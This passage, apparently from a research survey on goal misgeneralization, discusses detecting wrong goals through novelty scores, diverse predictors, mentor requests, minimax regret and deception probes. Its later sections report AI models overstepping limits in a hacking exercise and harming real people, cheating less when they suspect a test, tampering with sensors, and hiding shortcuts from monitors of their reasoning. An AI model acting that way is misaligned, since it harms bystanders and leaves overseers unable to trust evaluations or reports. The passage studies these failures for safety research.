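|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

In the paper's main result, the predicted shortlist reduced the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed score. However, the comparison scores each shortlist by its best member, and a developer without OOD data would not know which member that is. Compared with a random shortlist of the same size, the reduction is 36% to 65%. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

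### Harmless and harmful novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a distance score measures only whether an input produces unusual features. Training a classifier does not require it to learn features that separate its training classes from others. The researchers trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Every answer the network could give for a dog was wrong, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.537 because the network gave dogs much the same features as cats.

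Using only the most relevant directions in the features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average for networks trained on ImageNet. But directions that improved detection on one OOD dataset worsened it on others, so a developer would have to know the shift in advance to choose the right ones. This should be less of a problem for networks such as DINOv3, which are trained on far more varied images and are not limited to features that separate a few classes.

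Even a perfect novelty detector could not distinguish harmful from harmless novelty, because its score does not depend on the right answer. For example, if an agent runs past a coin that has been moved, whether it has failed depends on what its designers want, but the level's novelty score is the same either way.

An input can also have a large score when the risk is small. New background artwork changes most of the image but may leave the correct actions unchanged. Moving the coin can reverse the correct actions while changing only a few pixels, so a threshold low enough to catch the moved coin might also flag every level with new artwork.

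### Predictors trained to disagree

To find ambiguous inputs, a developer needs several rules that fit the training data. Independently trained networks often all learn the same rule, so some methods train predictors to give different answers on unlabelled inputs.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads $f_1, f_2,\dots$ to minimize

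$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D(f_i).$$

Here $L$ is a head's loss on the labelled training data, and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. $D$ penalizes a head whose mix of predictions is far from the expected mix, to keep it from classifying every unlabelled animal as a cow. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

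Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. A head that judges by the animal and one that judges by the background agree on half of them. Knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's, so $I$ is zero. If one head always gave the opposite of the other's answer, $I$ would be as high as for two identical heads, so the method does not reward merely reversing an answer.

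The developer then chooses between the heads:

1. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree.
2. Ask a person to label the few at the top.
3. Keep the head that gets most of them right.

In the example, one labeled image of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in every training image. With two heads and 16 labels, accuracy on the worst subgroup was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. In another test, DivDis with four labels did better than two other methods that used 128.

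Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network normally. The second also has to fit the training data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. If the two networks give class 1 probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

$$A=-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big].$$

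When $p_1=0.9$, the penalty is 1.71 if $p_2$ is also 0.9, but only 0.20 if $p_2$ is 0.1.

In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit always matched the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 12.3% of the randomly coloured digits right, and the better of the two D-BAT networks got 90.2%. On Camelyon17, the cancer tissue images, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, but only to 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images.

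D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. Most of their predictions had a probability below 0.7, while those of ordinary ensembles were often above 0.9.

### How much the predictors should disagree

How well both methods work depends on how the spurious feature relates to the label in the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) found that DivDis works best when the two are unrelated, and D-BAT when the spurious feature always points to the wrong label. Suppose the background is misleading in 25% of the unlabelled photographs. The animal rule and the background rule then disagree on 25% of them, but DivDis pushes for disagreement on about half and D-BAT on all of them. So if one predictor has learned the background rule, both methods push the other away from the animal rule.

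Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from the kind that suits a method best. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two predictors did not meaningfully improve it. If the background always matches the animal in the unlabelled data too, neither method can distinguish a rule based on the background from one based on the animal. For CoinRun, the unlabelled levels would have to include some in which the coin has been moved.

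ACE, a newer method that Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) present in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, trains for disagreement on only part of the unlabelled data. The developer sets a minimum share of inputs on which the rules should differ. With a share of 10% and 1,000 photographs, ACE finds the 50 most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and does not train them on the other 900 photographs.

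ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the chosen share was slightly below the true share, but did poorly when the chosen share was too high. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the share from the loss on held-out data, but they used the test results to set the cut-off for their estimate. They also warn that heads can satisfy the objective by disagreeing over features unrelated to the intended rule.

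Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on small language models in a task where an agent may tamper with sensors to hide a bad outcome. In the training data, "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" always coincide. The best existing method separated real from faked good outcomes better than ACE on both datasets, but only slightly better on one. Daniels and colleagues did not need new labels to choose between the heads, because they knew that the agent never tampers when the outcome really is good. So when the heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome must be right.

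Without such knowledge, someone has to supply a label. The heads can single out a photograph of a cow on sand, but their disagreement does not show which answer is right. It also does not show which rule a deployed model follows, because the heads are different models. To find that out, the developer would have to run the deployed model on the disputed photographs.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also look for risky situations while it acts and ask a supervisor what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the supervisor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose its next action.

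They tried seven signals for when to ask:

- Five measured uncertainty about the next action: the probability and the raw score of the most likely action, the same two quantities for the action that the agent actually chose, and the entropy of all the probabilities.
- Two came from Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. One version used the game image, and the other used the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer.

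All seven signals improved on the agent without help. The five uncertainty signals did about equally well, and the novelty signals did better. But asking for help at random moments, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the uncertainty signals and roughly matched the novelty signals.

The uncertainty signals usually came too late. The agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin and most often asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Random requests probably helped more because some came early enough for the supervisor to guide the agent to the coin. With the version of Deep-SVDD that used its activations, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent relation to the coin's appearance.

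The agent's overall uncertainty also barely changed. A threshold that would have triggered requests on 20% of steps in the training levels triggered them on about 20% of steps in the new levels. An agent that has learned to go right can have low uncertainty about its next action whether or not there is a coin in its path.

To see what better timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues used the new levels themselves to train policies that decide when to ask, which would not be possible before a real deployment. A policy that saw the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A policy that saw only the agent's activations asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. Both did far better than asking at random.

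Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. This would explain why the signals failed, but the evidence is indirect. Coins were often on ledges, so the second policy could have succeeded by asking there even if the activations contained some information about the coin. The experiment also covers only one game and one training algorithm.

### Minimax regret

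If developers can still train the agent, they can search for levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy and train on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this without naming the proxy in advance. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible expected reward, $V^*(\theta)$, and the policy's own, $V(\pi;\theta)$. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest in its worst level:

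$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\,\big[V^*(\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

If the cheese is rarely outside the corner of the maze, ordinary training can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. But an adversary that chooses levels to maximize regret would choose only those with the cheese elsewhere, where this mouse's regret can be close to 1. The paper proves that a policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 under any mix of the available levels. This rules out the corner-seeking mouse if ignoring the cheese would raise its average regret above 0.02 on some mix of those levels.

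In practice, training only approximates this objective. The researchers tested two methods in three grid worlds. One repeatedly returns to the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other also edits levels to make similar ones. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based versions learned the right goal when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere.

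Given the exact best possible reward, the editing method worked in all three worlds, even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals. When no levels separated them, the method worked only if its edits could create levels that did.

Estimating regret is harder when nobody knows the best possible reward. In one world, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect as many keys as possible. The researchers estimated the best reward in each level from the highest reward so far, but the mouse rarely got a high reward in levels with few chests. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

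Regret measures failure using the reward, so the reward must be correct in the levels that separate the goals. The paper states this assumption and notes that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases. If the reward came from a person or a reward model that also approved of going to the corner, the mouse would have no regret in levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the adversary would not be rewarded for choosing them.

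## Could such a signal reveal a misgeneralized goal?

Minimax training can keep a model from learning a wrong goal, but it doesn't help a developer who has already trained the model and wants to know which goal it learned. The best case for finding out with a label-free signal has five premises:

1. A model that has learned the wrong goal differs internally from one that has learned the right goal, even on inputs where both act alike.
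2. A developer can recognize this difference without knowing the intended behaviour on new inputs.
3. If researchers have measured how the signal relates to behaviour on small models, or on models they deliberately made flawed, the same relation holds for the model at hand.
4. The inputs on which the developer examines the model resemble those that will matter after deployment.
5. The signal keeps its meaning once developers select models by it or train on it.

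### Do realistic models learn wrong goals?

The argument has practical value only if models outside simple games learn wrong goals. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence for this weak. Every example in the review came from a demonstration, sometimes with a crude difference between training and testing, and none had caused real-world harm. Hadshar added that a wrong goal often makes a system incompetent too. A network that treats a ruler in a photograph as a sign of cancer will misdiagnose tumours, so its developers are unlikely to release it.

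There is now much more evidence of competent misbehaviour. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

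Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

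These incidents go well beyond the demonstrations available in 2023, but they may not be cases of goal misgeneralization, because a faulty reward could produce the same attack. If finishing a task and finishing it within its limits earned the same reward in training, the model may have learned the first goal when the second was intended. If training instead rewarded overstepping the limits, the reward was wrong.

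Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a more direct test for one wrong goal, pleasing whatever produces the reward instead of doing the task. They took checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned each on invented documents about what its grader likes and what some other authority, such as users or the law, likes. They tracked how the model's preferences about whom to please shifted during reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication on the open model Olmo 3, did not find this shift. One null result on one model is weak evidence about other models, but it does suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning need not produce this goal.

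### Is there an internal difference?

If two deterministic networks act differently on some input, their weights or architecture must differ. But the difference may not appear in their activations on in-distribution inputs.

Suppose two CoinRun agents both have a unit with the output

$$u=\max(0,\,s-1),$$

where $s$ is the distance in squares between the coin and the wall. In training the coin is always next to the wall, so $s=0$ and $u=0$. In agent A, a large weight connects this unit to the action "turn towards the coin". In agent B, that weight is zero. On training levels, every activation and every action probability is the same in both agents. With the coin six squares from the wall, $u=5$, and A turns towards the coin while B runs past it.

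Training cannot correct the weight, because its gradient is proportional to $u$, which is zero on every training level. Without weight decay, the weight keeps its random starting value, so the seed determines which agent the developer gets. The possible agents have identical confidence, agreement, rank and attention patterns on ID inputs, and identical sharpness for small changes to the weights.

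An agent may also have no single goal. Suppose the coin and the wall each attract an agent with a strength of one divided by the distance. In training, they lie in the same direction. If, in a test level, the coin is two squares behind the agent and the wall is five squares ahead, the agent turns back for the coin (0.5 against 0.2). If the coin is ten squares behind, the agent continues to the wall (0.1 against 0.2). What the agent pursues depends on the level, so a signal that reported only "coin" or only "wall" as the agent's goal would be wrong on some levels.

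In both examples the weights already determine what the agent will do on any new level, and running it on levels with a moved coin would reveal that behavior. The examples show that markers computed from ID activations aren't guaranteed to reveal a misgeneralized goal, but they don't show that such markers usually fail. In the bracket networks, attention heads partly predicted the learned rule from ID strings, which is evidence that ID activations sometimes contain a trace of the rule.

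A different objection is that the model may contain no goal to find. Hadshar suggests that the distinction between behaving as if one had a wrong goal and "actually" having one may be misplaced, since a capable system that behaves this way is misaligned whatever its internal representations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy has internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes.

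Ngo and colleagues' clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the world, one predicts how actions will change it, and one predicts the reward. PlaNet simulates many sequences of actions and looks for those with a high predicted reward. A developer could feed imagined states to the reward predictor of such an agent and see which ones score highly. These scores could still mislead, as they did in CoinRun, where the critic gave its highest values to the wall. Ngo and colleagues treat how much agents made of a single network, without separate parts, plan in this way as an open question.

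Such a signal could still reveal a misgeneralized goal if goals are only patterns of behaviour, because it would need to correlate with the behaviour but wouldn't need to locate a goal inside the network. But then two networks can produce the same pattern through different mechanisms, and a signal that works for one may not work for the other.

### Recognizing a wrong goal

Confidence, agreement, effective rank and sharpness at best measure how well a model functions in general. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can still be confident, agree with its copies and have features with high effective rank. Most of the estimators in ODP-Bench similarly gave misleading results for networks that relied on spurious correlations.

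An agent that predicts the world better can even produce a worse outcome. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent like PlaNet whose reward predictor is biased. Improving its predictions of the world would make it less likely to act incompetently, but would also help it plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

Other signals point to a specific candidate for the learned goal. A hierarchical attention head indicates one of two rules, a trait direction indicates a trait such as power-seeking, and the test by Apollo Research and OpenAI indicates the pursuit of the grader's approval. Somebody has to think of the candidate first. One can defend this requirement on the grounds that a few candidates are unwanted in almost any application. For example, a developer who finds that a model is deceiving its users does not need to know the right answer to each of their questions to recognize the problem.

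Probes can detect deception, but a model can pursue a wrong goal without deceiving anybody. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two equally hostile versions of a language model, a "liar" that hid its hostility and a "fanatic" that rationalized it. Linear probes, built from differences between average activations, detected the liar but missed the fanatic. When the researchers gave both models hostile responses written in advance, including a rationalization for the fanatic, the probes detected both. The proposed explanation is that the probes depend on a sign of inner conflict, which the fanatic's own rationalizations lack. The main model was Mistral 7B, with consistent results on Gemma 3 4B. Both are small, and deliberately built liars and fanatics may be more clear-cut than any that arise by accident.

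The CoinRun agent is closer to the fanatic, since it has nothing to hide. A model that talks itself into believing its victims are simulated may be closer to the fanatic too. Mythos 5's actions conflicted with its own answers about whether those actions would do harm, which provided another clue. A developer can look for such conflicts without labelling each case, but a model that consistently approves of its wrong goal would not show any.

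### From calibration models to the model at hand

Developers already rely on inferences from other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws partly on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes to argue that current models have no severe hidden misalignment.

A probe may fail to reveal a misgeneralized goal because it is itself a classifier with a training distribution. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can have good in-distribution performance whether it has learned a behaviour or only features correlated with it. A common training set for deception probes presents the same statements under two system prompts, one telling the model to be an honest assistant and the other telling it to be dishonest. A probe could do well on this set by recognizing the instruction to be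 dishonest.

The same work therefore uses test sets that differ from the training pairs. One has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The user's question and the assistant's answer are the same in both versions, and only the background information in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive. Another has 371 scenarios in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie. These are better tests, but each scenario still tests for a kind of deception that the person who wrote it had in mind.

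The most optimistic results on transfer are in *Rift* (2026). Activations from different models are not directly comparable, because the models have different numbers of units and their units mean different things. The researchers therefore ran 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each new activation vector $z$ by its similarity to the 48 resulting vectors:

$$r(z)=\big(\cos(z,a_1),\dots,\cos(z,a_{48})\big).$$

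Every model then gives 48 numbers with roughly comparable meanings. A probe built on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2 without any examples from them. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with strict length matching. Controls for length gave mixed results across model families, so some of that transfer may reflect length differences between deceptive and honest answers.

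Detection is harder in realistic agents. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the records of Gemini agents working with tools. A probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases with the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. A detector that also covered concealment and equivocation had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of cases at the 2% setting.

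Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that takes many turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a harmless 30-turn task would trigger at least one with probability $1-0.98^{30}$, or about 45%.

In this test, the researchers replayed Gemini's records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to that model's activations instead of Gemini's. This is convenient for anyone without access to an agent's internals, but it measures how one model represents what another has visibly done. It could not reveal a goal that had left no trace in the records.

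Probes often need adjusting for a new model too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) extended an existing deception-detection method to Chinese language models, and tried ten pairs of instructions and every layer to find the best configuration. The trait-space alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint of one larger Qwen model until its developers calibrated it on that model.

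A developer can calibrate a signal for deception on the model being tested by telling the model to lie and recording what happens. But the developer can't tell it to pursue a goal that nobody suspects. Calibration would require examples of the model pursuing that goal, and anyone who had them would already know about the problem. This seems to be the weakest point of the argument. Evidence that deception looks similar across models makes it more plausible that other tendencies do too, but it doesn't replace examples of those tendencies.

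### When a model recognizes a test

A developer examines a model on test inputs, and recent models often suspect that an input is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs (also reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

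A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gives some idea of how much behaviour can change. Models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, and the earlier Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and it covers only one added line.

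Suppose a model cheats in 7% of the runs in which it suspects a test and 34% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs before deployment, the developer measures a cheating rate of about 8%. If it suspects one in only 10% of cases after deployment, the real rate is about 31%. These suspicion rates are illustrative, not estimates for Fable or Mythos.

Internal signals have the same problem if recognition of a test changes the activations along with the behaviour. A low reading for power-seeking might then apply only when the model detects a test. But that recognition may also be visible inside the model. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and an AI judge then scored each one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts received a score indicating that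 the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic's published assessment gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a developer knows that the measurements are distorted but cannot correct them.

A clean result is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested, but a bad result is affected less. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

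Inputs can also differ in ways unrelated to suspicion. The CoinRun agent cannot recognize a test, but if no test level has a moved coin, the unit that distinguishes agent A from agent B never activates. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations in its risk report: evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

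### Selecting and training on the signal

A developer who trusts a signal will be tempted to improve it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This happened in a small training run that did not feed into any released model. Over the run, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

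If shortcuts increased in line with those features, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent ones rising from about 11 to 46 and those the model mentioned falling from about 89 to 80. Judged by how often its reasoning used the language of shortcuts, the model would have seemed to improve a lot while it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the process applying the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

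This result concerns written reasoning, so it is only an analogy for activations. A model can leave out a sentence and still take the shortcut, but an activation that helps cause a behaviour may be harder to remove without changing that behaviour. A signal that merely accompanies the behaviour, as the sign-matching attention heads may, could be removed without changing it. Ngo and colleagues expect the same problem with any penalty on visible misbehaviour, because supervisors will find it hard to tell a better model from one that misbehaves more subtly.

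The obvious precaution is to keep the signal out of training, and Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Developers may become more tempted to train on signals from activations, because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

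Choosing between finished models also puts pressure on a signal, though less. Suppose a probe catches 90% of models with a wrong goal and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and a developer retrains with new seeds until a model passes. If one run in ten learns a wrong goal, about 1% of the models that pass have one, but if nine runs in ten do, half of the models that pass have one. Recording how many models failed before one passed helps the developer tell these situations apart, because 82% of runs pass in the first and only 18% in the second.

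That calculation assumes that the probe's misses are random. If the probe always misses one kind of wrong goal, such as one that the model rationalizes, retraining until a model passes will favour models with that kind of goal, and running the same probe again on the chosen model will not reveal it.
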